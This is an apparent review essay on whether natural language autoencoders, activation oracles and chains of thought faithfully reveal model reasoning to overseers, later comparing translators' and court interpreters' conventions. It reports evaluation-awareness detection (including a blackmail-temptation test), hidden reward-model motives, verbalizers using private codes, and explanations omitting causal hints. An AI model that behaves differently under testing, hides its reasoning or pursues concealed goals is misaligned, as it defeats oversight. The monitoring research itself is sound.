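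The comparison with real use is essential because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so even a small error rate can produce many false flags. If each description had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test for no reason, and the errors were independent, about 22% of transcripts would be flagged (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The low flag rate in ordinary use shows that such errors are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. The researchers also found flags in 2 of 50 coding sessions at Anthropic, both of which were about designing evaluations.

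In a further experiment, pushing the model's activations toward or away from a state associated with being tested moved the measure in the expected direction. In another, rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

These results show that the verbalizer responds to something that differs between tests and real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this could be an artificial-sounding prompt or the format of a benchmark, even if the model has no belief about being tested. A student may notice that a question has four options without thinking "this is an exam". The objection is fair, and none of the three comparisons rules it out. Still, it is useful for a developer to know that a model reacts to artificial prompts, because that reaction could also make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative.

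The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 voiced its suspicion more often than the verbalizer detected it. The sample was small, at fifty tokens from a reply that runs to thousands, but the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even beside the sentence where the model voiced it. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so checking every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

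### What a good reconstruction leaves open

Denamganaï gives a short proof that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will understand a description correctly. If a verbalizer always swaps "rewarded" and "penalized", and the reconstructor swaps them back before doing anything else, the score stays the same but readers are misled.

In symbols, let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any consistent swap of one text for another. The new verbalizer applies V and then σ. The new reconstructor undoes σ and then applies R. So

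(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

and the score cannot change. The proof shows what is possible, not what happens in practice. The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely, and so does the test with French.

Errors in single claims are a more realistic worry. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing the whole text lowered the score only a little, while masking the content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

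The 2% is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic that Dingeto knew to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the activations recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. Dingeto takes this to mean that the activations largely lacked those facts. But the model's output stage did pick up such details when predicting the next word, so some of them may have been present in a form the classifier could not detect. Where a detail was missing, the verbalizer made one up, which is a different failure from misreporting a detail that was there.

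Dingeto found private codes in toy NLAs that described simple made-up stories. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A second reconstructor that had never worked with the verbalizer could not use the false wording but could still use the true claims.

In practice, an overseer needs to be able to tell a true account from a false one. Denamganaï tested whether a reader can do this with the released NLAs for two small open models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A judge, also a language model, read the verbalizer's description and picked the account that best matched it.

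Some line-ups gave themselves away, so Denamganaï also ran the judge with the description of a different conversation. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right description covers:

gain = (score − score with the wrong description) ÷ (1 − score with the wrong description)

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 26%. A judge given the conversation itself gained 99.7%.

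The descriptions did much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen across different kinds of reader. So they identify the conversation but give little reliable information about its details. This fits the argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can pick out an activation without correctly describing what it does.

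### Whose knowledge is it?

A description could also be true but give the overseer no information about the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether verbalizers reveal anything a reader could not get from the input text. It tests two older methods on models with 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations.

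Earlier researchers had tested these methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the input text but no activations. With Llama, it was right 64% of the time, the same as LIT and well ahead of Patchscopes at 38%. With a second model family, it beat both. Success on these questions therefore cannot show that a verbalizer is getting information from the target model's activations.

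They then taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their home countries and favourite foods, without teaching them to the verbalizer. When the facts were entirely made up, neither method produced any correct answers, though the target had learned the facts. They also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the facts to the verbalizer but not the target. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report, but the two methods gave correct answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of these would be lucky guesses, but the verbalizers were clearly answering about people the target had not been taught about.

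Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and there are reasons to expect NLAs to do better. An NLA's verbalizer isn't given a question, so it has less to base a guess on, and it loses reward if its description ignores the activation. Bazzani and Mossing's results also address part of the criticism. They asked a small Qwen model to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better from the verbalizer's descriptions of its own activations than from the text, whereas the older methods had done worse than a reader given only the text.

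Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than Qwen, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. A strong reader can therefore get much of what a verbalizer extracts from a weak model without using a verbalizer.

The concern about the verbalizer's own knowledge applies more directly to one of Anthropic's best results. Researchers secretly trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes. They also gave it documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models' biases. An automated auditor found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

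Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer began as a copy of the same altered model, so it had also learned about the invented study. When a description mentioned known biases of reward models, that information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training. An auditor can discover the secret either way, but someone who wants to know what the model was computing when it added the chocolate needs to know which source the description came from.

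### Steps and causes

Overseers would most like a verbalizer to show reasoning that the model never writes down. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with maths problems that the Qwen model had to answer at once, and checked whether a description of its last activation mentioned a plausible method. Scores rose early in training and later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may leave out the method if some other detail helps the reconstructor more.

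The released NLA for Gemma-3-27B can sometimes translate internal states into prose quite well. For example, when the model gives the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the NLA's description includes the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. More often, the right method or number appears among several irrelevant ones, with no coherent route to the answer. Even a good description is hard to interpret, because a verbalizer that has inferred the problem and the answer could fill in the steps between them itself.

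Causes are even harder to put into prose. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* asks a model opinion questions with and without pressure, such as a claim that most people chose option C. Sood trained a simple classifier to recover three things from the wording of the descriptions of the model's internal states. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

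| What the classifier looked for | Score |
|---|---|
| Which way the pressure pointed | 0.814 |
| Which answer the model gave | 0.992 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.601 |

A linear probe, a basic classifier that reads the activations directly, did better on the last of these by 0.06 to 0.28, so the activations did contain the information. On another set of questions, the descriptions scored 0.83 or higher. However, that set contained only 32 distinct claims, and similar wording may have helped.

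Sood then added to the descriptions a sentence stating whether the pressure had changed the answer. True sentences helped the reconstructor no more than false ones. If this result holds, training did not reward the verbalizer for mentioning the cause.

Denamganaï found much the same with hints like those Chen and colleagues used. A probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Researchers keep finding the same omission in chains of thought, but these descriptions came from a separate model that was not justifying an answer of its own.

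Most of these failures come from NLAs for models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and the verbalizers for Claude may describe causes better. The Opus 4.6 descriptions did point to the right cause in the case of the rigged tool, but that was one case, and the researchers had another method ready to check it.

### Asking a question instead

A reader of an NLA gets whatever the verbalizer writes, but can ask an activation oracle specific questions. Researchers at Anthropic trained oracles to answer questions about hidden instructions given to the target, answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a text is positive in tone, and predict the words before or after an activation.

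The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets. One model gave hints about a word that it would never state. They took its activation just before it began to reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests of this general kind.

Oracles developed from the question-answering method that Li and colleagues criticized, so the criticism applies to them more directly than to NLAs. The secret-word results are good evidence against the strongest form of that criticism, because the researchers trained the oracle on the original model, before anyone taught the target its secret word. The oracle therefore had no way to identify the word without the activation.

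An oracle may also attribute its own inferences to the model. In an example from Anthropic's researchers, a model's activation represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle that receives the activation and a question about nationality might draw that conclusion itself. NLAs could make the same mistake, but a question makes it more likely because it indicates what sort of answer to produce. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted mentions. When Opus 4.6 kept switching into Russian with English-speaking users, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the switch, though nobody had asked about it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

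Oracles are also sensitive to wording. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rephrasing moved their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an explanation about making a brand name memorable. The researchers found such inventions harder to interpret than those of an NLA because the oracle had shaped its answer to fit the question. An overseer could ask an oracle the same question in several ways and distrust any answer that changes with the phrasing, though an oracle can also be consistently wrong.

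## Do readers trust fluent explanations more than they should?

An oracle's invented answer does harm only if an overseer believes it. Some of the evidence on whether people believe fluent texts too readily comes from translation.

A juror who knows no Spanish understands a Spanish-speaking witness only through the interpreter's English. In *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, Berk-Seligson (2002) studied how people react to interpreted testimony. In an experiment summarised in *Remaining impartial*, an Open University course text, mock jurors thought better of a Spanish-speaking witness when the interpreter changed a plain "no" to "no, sir", or used more formal English than the Spanish called for. They generally found the witness less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter put the testimony into the passive voice.

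These jurors attributed the interpreter's style to the witness. Venuti complained of the same illusion of transparency, which in a courtroom could affect a verdict.

Jurors also treat hedges and words like "well" as signs of doubt, so an interpreter who drops them makes a witness sound surer. In the experiment in *Well…ah…*, jurors heard a prosecution witness testify in Spanish through an interpreter. They convicted the defendant 47% of the time when the witness spoke without hedges and hesitations, and 34% when the witness used them. This suggests that a verdict can depend on the kind of words that a fluent summary of a model's reasoning would probably cut. But the 13-point difference doesn't measure how much an interpreter can change a verdict, because the hedging was part of the witness's own style and its effect depended on the jurors' main language.

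### Clumsy sentences and wrong meanings

People who read machine translations usually can't check the meaning, but they can tell when the English is clumsy. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested whether clumsy English or a wrong meaning reduces trust in a translation system more. Their pilot survey had 89 usable responses. Each person read five machine-translated news passages. After each one, they rated their trust in the system, saw a human translation and rated the system again. Everyone saw the same good translations except in the fourth position, where 29 people saw another good one, 32 a clumsy one and 28 a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

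After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, but it recovered after one more good translation. After the misleading translation, trust fell by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Readers rated the misleading translation slightly higher after seeing the human version that contradicted it, though that rise was probably due to chance.

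Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether readers understood that the two versions disagreed, so some may never have realised that the fluent one had misled them. The clumsy passage was also hard to follow. Half of the people who answered every other comprehension question correctly got the question about that passage wrong, so readers may have been reacting to confusion as well as style.

In a larger follow-up, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. In each of four rounds, visitors saw a Spanish message with an English translation, chose which of two pictures it described, and learned whether they were right. The second and third translations contained errors that could lead visitors to the wrong picture. One message said the speaker had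 stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor. The translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but the type of error made no significant difference to their confidence. The study found no sign that those with no Spanish noticed clumsy phrases such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. This is weak evidence that they missed them, because the group had only 63 people, divided among three kinds of error.

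Afterwards, the visitors rated how willing they were to use the system again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 after clumsy English, 2.90 after errors of meaning that affected the choice of picture, and 3.00 after errors of meaning that did not. The first two figures do not differ significantly. So errors of meaning can put readers off a system about as much as clumsy English does, at least when readers discover that the errors hurt their results. But an overseer who reads a misleading account of a model's reasoning may never discover that it was misleading.

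Xiao and colleagues also think that people who didn't know Spanish often relied on the translations because they had no other way to decide, rather than because they believed them. If so, some apparent overtrust reflects a lack of alternatives, and warning readers that the text may be wrong would not help much.

### Exoplanations

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that the text a model writes when asked to explain an answer should not be called an explanation. The model runs again and predicts more text, without using a record of the computation behind the answer. Sarkar proposed the word "exoplanation" because the text comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

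Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and that well-known legal databases contained them.

The argument is strongest for explanations that a model gives after a short answer, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1, and weaker where the model needs its written steps to reach the answer. Even an explanation written afterwards may reflect some of the original computation, since the model can still draw on activations from the earlier text. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help predict a model's other answers, which also suggests that they contain some information about the computation.

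Sarkar accepts a different objection, that an explanation can be useful without describing how the model reached its answer. When a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does rather than how the model came up with it. An explanation can also give the user arguments to weigh. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning written for this purpose, to help people check and correct a model's answers to maths problems.

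Readers use explanations to check whether an answer is right and to understand how the model works. Most of the experiments with people concern the first purpose.

### Can people check answers better with an explanation?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or trivia.

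In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. In UC Irvine's announcement (2025) of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers calls this difference a "discrimination gap". The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

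The second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Depending on the model, the long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The 179 readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations. But they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, so the extra text did not make them better at spotting wrong answers.

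These models are old, and their explanations were short by current standards. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of text that reasoning models now show. In the study, 559 people were given ten logic questions of the type used for admission to American law schools, with an AI assistant that was right on exactly half of them. Some saw only the assistant's answer, some saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and some saw the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

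| Average | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they got right | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two columns are comparable because GPT-5 was the assistant in both. The summaries slightly increased people's trust in the assistant but did not improve their scores. People with summaries did not overestimate themselves significantly more than people without them. The third column is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and they also hid its answer behind a button. Either change could have lowered the scores, so the result is poor evidence that reading the full reasoning makes people worse at logic questions.

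In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge answers to Indian engineering entrance exam questions that they could not easily solve themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, four of them wrong, and could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

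| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The table does not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who read the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation would achieve. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers use to measure false trust, was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%, against 41.9% with the full reasoning).

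The one-sided argument comes closest to the pattern they describe, and the two-sided version protected best against wrong answers. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of 5 or even 10 points could easily be chance. Having a second model argue against an answer costs little, so someone should repeat the comparison with more people.

Readers can also check the reasoning itself for flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning about pictures of everyday moral situations. Each of 800 crowd workers read one piece of reasoning and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported errors in 69% of the texts that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that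 had none, so the share of readers who actually noticed an omission may be below 39%.

Readers who missed an error agreed with the AI's verdict almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did. Some may have reasonably assumed that the missing step was too obvious to mention. But omissions were the most common fault in the ordinary reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined, and the fault those models had the most trouble detecting. A chain of thought that argues for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint contains this kind of omission.

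Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", reduced the share of readers who reported an error from 47% to 40.5%, but reported trust stayed at 2.70 on a seven-point scale. Measuring only trust would therefore have shown no effect of the wording.

These experiments varied the length, tone or type of explanation, but none isolated fluency. The best evidence that an explanation can help people check an answer still comes from OpenAI's prover-verifier games, though these used maths solutions, whose steps a reader can verify one at a time. Steyvers and colleagues' readers mostly lacked the knowledge to do that.

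Difficult text can impress people too. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people, in which jargon made explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. People assumed that the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. An overseer might make the same assumption about a dense chain of thought, so making renderings less fluent would not by itself make readers more careful.

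### Do people understand the model better?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of two open models, R1 and Qwen-3, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. In each, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed a target sentence when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

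In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints looks like the obvious choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model went on to plan what it should find first.

The example also shows a limit of the test. The model could do without the earlier sentence about 60 metres because the problem itself states the length. The "Hmm" sentence affected what the model wrote next, but it may not have affected the total. People's low scores therefore show that they can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but they may still have a fair idea of how the model calculated the answer.

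Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict what the model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. The explanations improved people's predictions. They also helped other models predict the answers, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one.

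This is evidence that explanations can be informative about a model, but it comes from an easy case. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether all birds fly, and its explanation mentions penguins. A reader can infer that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether some birds fly. The reader can make this prediction because the explanation reveals what the model treats as true, even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

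Explanations may help less with behaviour that is hard to predict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes, using five models instead of people as readers. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any reader predict what would change the behaviour. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations became specific and confident but were often wrong. They helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones.

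Feeling that one understands a model is different from being able to predict it. In the four user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found R1's raw reasoning harder to follow than summaries of it or explanations written afterwards. Palod and colleagues asked readers whether a text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Readers said yes for 56.5% of R1's own reasoning and for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written after seeing R1's answers. Those arguments could have described R1's computation only by coincidence. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a readable text can give people an unwarranted sense of understanding.

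### Would trained overseers do better?

The readers in the five studies by Steyvers, Fernandes, Palod, Park, Levy and their colleagues were all crowd workers, not trained overseers.

Unlike these readers, an overseer at an AI company can run the code, search the record of what an agent did, and learn from earlier cases which kinds of explanation tend to be wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who would struggle to verify the answers, and Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia. But overseers may have to read far more than eight explanations, often about work they could not do themselves.

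General experience may not be enough. Levy and colleagues found that people did about equally badly at their task whatever their education or experience with AI. But the participants were not practised at reading chains of thought, and during the test they got no feedback on whether their answers were right, which training might provide.

Overseers could practise working out their own answer before reading the model's. In the experiments on jargon, people who tried to write their own explanations became less impressed by poor ones. Fernandes and colleagues similarly recommend that an assistant ask for users' reasoning before showing its own reasoning or answer. They had hidden the answer behind a button for one group, partly to make people think for themselves first, and that group got the lowest scores. But those people had already read the model's full reasoning before they reached the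 button, so the experiment did not test the advice.

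## How do translators and interpreters mark what they could not carry over?

An overseer who works out an answer before reading a model's explanation still cannot see what the explanation leaves out. Someone who can compare the explanation with its source has to point out the omissions. Translators can compare a translation with the original, and they have several conventions for showing readers where the two differ.

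In Job 40:15, God describes an enormous animal that eats grass like an ox. The King James translators of 1611 were not sure which animal this was, so they kept its Hebrew name, "behemoth", and wrote in the margin, "Or, the elephant, as some think". Readers can see that the verse names a particular animal, that the translators could not identify it, and that the elephant is a guess. If they had written "elephant" in the verse, it would have read more smoothly, but readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

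### Words left untranslated

Translators who keep a foreign word and add a short explanation, or gloss, suggest that English has no equivalent, but they sometimes have other reasons for keeping it. The Catholic translators of the Rheims New Testament of 1582 wrote "azymes" for unleavened bread and "pasche" for Passover, and explained such words in a glossary. The King James translators, in their preface *The Translators to the Reader*, accused them of choosing these words "to darken the sense".

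The accusation was partisan, since the Rheims translators did supply the glossary. The King James translators also kept "baptism" where some Puritans preferred "washing". Still, a reader cannot tell from the word "azymes" alone whether English lacked an equivalent or the translator chose not to use it.

The French philosopher Barbara Cassin edited the *Dictionary of Untranslatables*, a reference book on words that resist translation, published in French in 2004 and in English in 2014. Cassin calls these words untranslatable because people keep translating them without settling on a version, not because they cannot be translated. The Russian word *pravda*, for example, can mean truth or justice. A translator who writes "truth" in one sentence and "justice" in the next may be right both times, but English readers will not know that the author used the same word. A dictionary entry can show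 them that the two languages divide these meanings differently, which would have been a difficulty for a more skilful translator too.

### Notes and prefaces

A note can also explain what a speaker was using the words to do. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who translated proverbs from the Akan language of Ghana with his mother, Peggy Appiah, argued for such notes in his 1993 essay "Thick Translation". One of the proverbs says roughly that a matter that troubles the Akan is something the people of Gonja use to play the *brekete* drum.

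Apart from the name of the drum, this is plain English, but few English readers will understand it. They need to know that the Gonja live to the north of the Akan, that one people's trouble can be another's entertainment, and when someone might want to say so. Appiah called a translation "thick" if its notes and glosses placed the text in its cultural and linguistic setting. He was thinking of classrooms, where readers have time to read the notes.

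The King James translators used their margins more narrowly, to give a second possible meaning where they were unsure of the first. Some people objected that showing uncertainty would weaken scripture's authority in settling disputes. The translators replied that some Hebrew words occur only once, so nobody can work out their meaning by comparing passages, and that Hebrew scholars themselves disagreed about the names of certain birds, beasts and precious stones. They thought wise readers would rather keep an open mind than be "captivated to one, when it may be the other". They also believed that no doubtful passage concerned salvation, which must have made the doubts easier to admit.

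In their preface, the translators warn that they did not always use the same English word for the same Hebrew or Greek one. After translating a word as "purpose", they felt free to write "intent" the next time. Berman would have disliked this policy, but readers who know about it will not assume that two English words stand for two different words in the original. A preface can cover a habit that affects every page, which a marginal note cannot, but it does not show readers each place where the habit matters.

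### Italics for supplied words

Translators often have to add words, such as the verb in "I am the LORD", which Hebrew can leave out but English needs. *Chapters, Verses, Punctuation, Spelling, and Italics in the King James Version* (Jackson, Judd and Seely, 2006) traces the practice of setting such words in a different type to Latin and French Bibles of the 1530s. The King James Bible adopted it in 1611, using small roman letters among the heavy black-letter type. Later editions used roman type for the main text and italics for the additions.

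In 2 Samuel 21:19, the added words change who dies. In the Hebrew, a man named Elhanan kills Goliath, although in an earlier chapter David kills him. In the King James version, Elhanan kills "*the brother of* Goliath". The translators took the added words from a parallel passage in 1 Chronicles. F. H. A. Scrivener, who edited the King James text in the nineteenth century, thought the words had been lost from Samuel but preserved in Chronicles. Many scholars now think they were added in Chronicles to remove the contradiction.

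The italics show readers that the words are not in the Hebrew of this verse, but they don't show where the words came from or that this addition matters more than the "am" in "I am the LORD".

Italics also had other uses, which Scrivener lists in *On the use of the Italic type by the Translators*. In John 8:6, Jesus writes on the ground "as though he heard them not", a phrase an editor italicised in 1769 because of doubts about whether it belonged in the Greek text. So a reader cannot tell from the italics whether the translators added the words or the ancient manuscripts disagree about them.

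The marking was also uneven. Jackson and colleagues report that John 11 had no words in special type in 1611, fifteen in a 1638 edition and nineteen in a 1979 edition. A reader who relied on the type in 1611 would have concluded that the translators had added nothing to that chapter.

Readers who do not know the convention may take italics for emphasis. In 1 Kings 13:27, a prophet tells his sons to saddle his ass, and the verse ends, "And they saddled *him*." Read with emphasis on "him", this sounds as if they put the saddle on their father.

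Most modern Bibles have given up the practice, and a 2005 Cambridge edition of the King James text removed it. The main argument for this, given by Jackson and colleagues, is that words needed to express the meaning in English are part of the translation. That is a good reason to stop marking "am", but not "the brother of", which English grammar did not require.

### Brackets and facing pages

Scholars who edit damaged texts use a more detailed system. These are some of the signs on Papyri.info, an online collection of ancient documents:

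| Sign | What it means |
|---|---|
| [abc] | The text has disappeared, and the editor has restored it |
| [....] | Letters have disappeared, one for each dot, and the editor cannot restore them |
| Dots under letters | The letters are damaged or unclear |
| ⟨abc⟩ | The scribe left these letters out by mistake, and the editor has added them |
| {abc} | The scribe wrote these letters by mistake, and the editor has removed them |
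| vac. | The scribe left the space empty |

Editors also estimate how much text is missing. Papyri.info treats any figure above eight letters as imprecise, even when the editor printed an exact number of dots.

Specialists can read a page full of these signs, but most people would find it exhausting. In *If Not, Winter*, her translation of Sappho's fragments, the poet and classicist Anne Carson (2002) reduces the system to a single square bracket. She explains that it stands for destroyed papyrus or for letters that are not quite legible. In fragment 8, four of the five lines contain only a bracket, and the other is "]Atthis for you".

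Carson admits that she does not bracket every gap, because doing so would turn the page into "a blizzard of marks". She describes the brackets as an aesthetic gesture rather than an accurate record.

This simplification hides details that are visible in the Greek text on the facing page. Three of the four empty lines in fragment 8 still have a few Greek letters, though not enough to make a word. In the line that names Atthis, the Greek bracket comes after the first letter of the name, which means that an editor supplied that letter. The English puts the bracket before the name, so the whole name appears to have survived. A reader who knows only the Greek alphabet and the editor's signs can discover this, but the facing page is little help to someone who knows neither.

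Carson does not use brackets for lines that survive because other ancient authors quoted them. For example, a grammarian quoted "Do I still long for my virginity?" to make a point about spelling. The sentence is complete, but the rest of the song is lost, so nobody knows whether the speaker is Sappho or a bride in a wedding song. Carson's introduction warns readers not to take the lack of brackets as a sign that nothing is missing.

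### Interpreters in court

Readers of a translation can stop to look at a note, but people listening to an interpreter have to follow the conversation as it happens, and often nobody else in the room can check the interpreter's words. Courts in the United States therefore give interpreters written rules.

U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require interpreters to keep the speaker's level of language "without altering, omitting, or adding anything". Interpreters must also correct any mistakes they discover, and tell the court immediately if they doubt they can do the job properly. Indiana Courts forbid interpreters to tone down, improve, summarize or edit what someone says. The *Code of Ethics* of TAJIT, an association of court interpreters in Texas, requires them to keep hedges, false starts and repetitions.

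Under California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025), if a witness rambles, "Yeah, well, right, okay, right?", the interpreter rambles too. The interpreter doesn't convert twenty kilos to pounds, even if the jurors think in pounds. If a lawyer misspeaks, the interpreter repeats the error in the other language.

Interpreters can do all this without translating word for word. California's interpreters replace an idiom with an equivalent one if they can, and Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) rejects literal versions that distort the meaning. TAJIT wants the result to sound natural. An interpreter can use fluent grammar but must not make a hesitant witness sound decisive.

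California's guide also tells interpreters to keep ambiguous statements ambiguous, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a witness who says "*Me pegó*" in Spanish could mean "he hit me" or "she hit me", because Spanish does not need a pronoun here, but English does. An interpreter who guesses "he" produces a natural sentence but may put the wrong person under suspicion. The guide requires the interpreter to ask first, for example by saying, "May the interpreter request a clarification?"

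Interpreters use "I" for the witness, so they refer to themselves in the third person. Otherwise, someone reading the transcript could not tell which of them was speaking. According to Korp Edwards's summary in *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III* (2012), the code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators also requires interpreters to make clear when they are speaking for themselves.

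When a term has no equivalent, California's interpreters leave it in the original language and spell it for the court reporter. The judge or a lawyer can then ask what it means. In Nevada, the interpreter asks the court's permission to explain the term. Under either rule, everyone in the room learns there is a problem with the word.

An interruption is better than a smooth guess mainly because a guess can be almost impossible to find later. California Courts remind interpreters that judges and jurors have only the interpretation to rely on, and that the court reporter takes down only what the interpreter says. If the interpreter chooses "he", the written record doesn't show that the pronoun was missing. An interruption takes a few seconds, and the witness is there to answer.

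Guessing also takes decisions away from lawyers, who may want to press a witness on a vague answer, and from jurors, who may want to consider why it was vague. Nevada Courts explain that the English record should reflect exactly what the person said, and that the person should be on an equal footing with an English speaker. An interpreter who repairs an incoherent answer makes the witness seem more reliable than an English speaker who gave the same answer. The mock-juror experiments suggest that such changes in style can affect how people judge a witness.

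The rules for mistakes follow the same principle, though California's sample wording makes the interpreter's mistake sound like the witness's. In the sample, the interpreter asks to correct the record, then states that when the witness said "house", "they meant to say 'cottage'". It would be clearer to state that the interpreter said "house" for a word that means "cottage".

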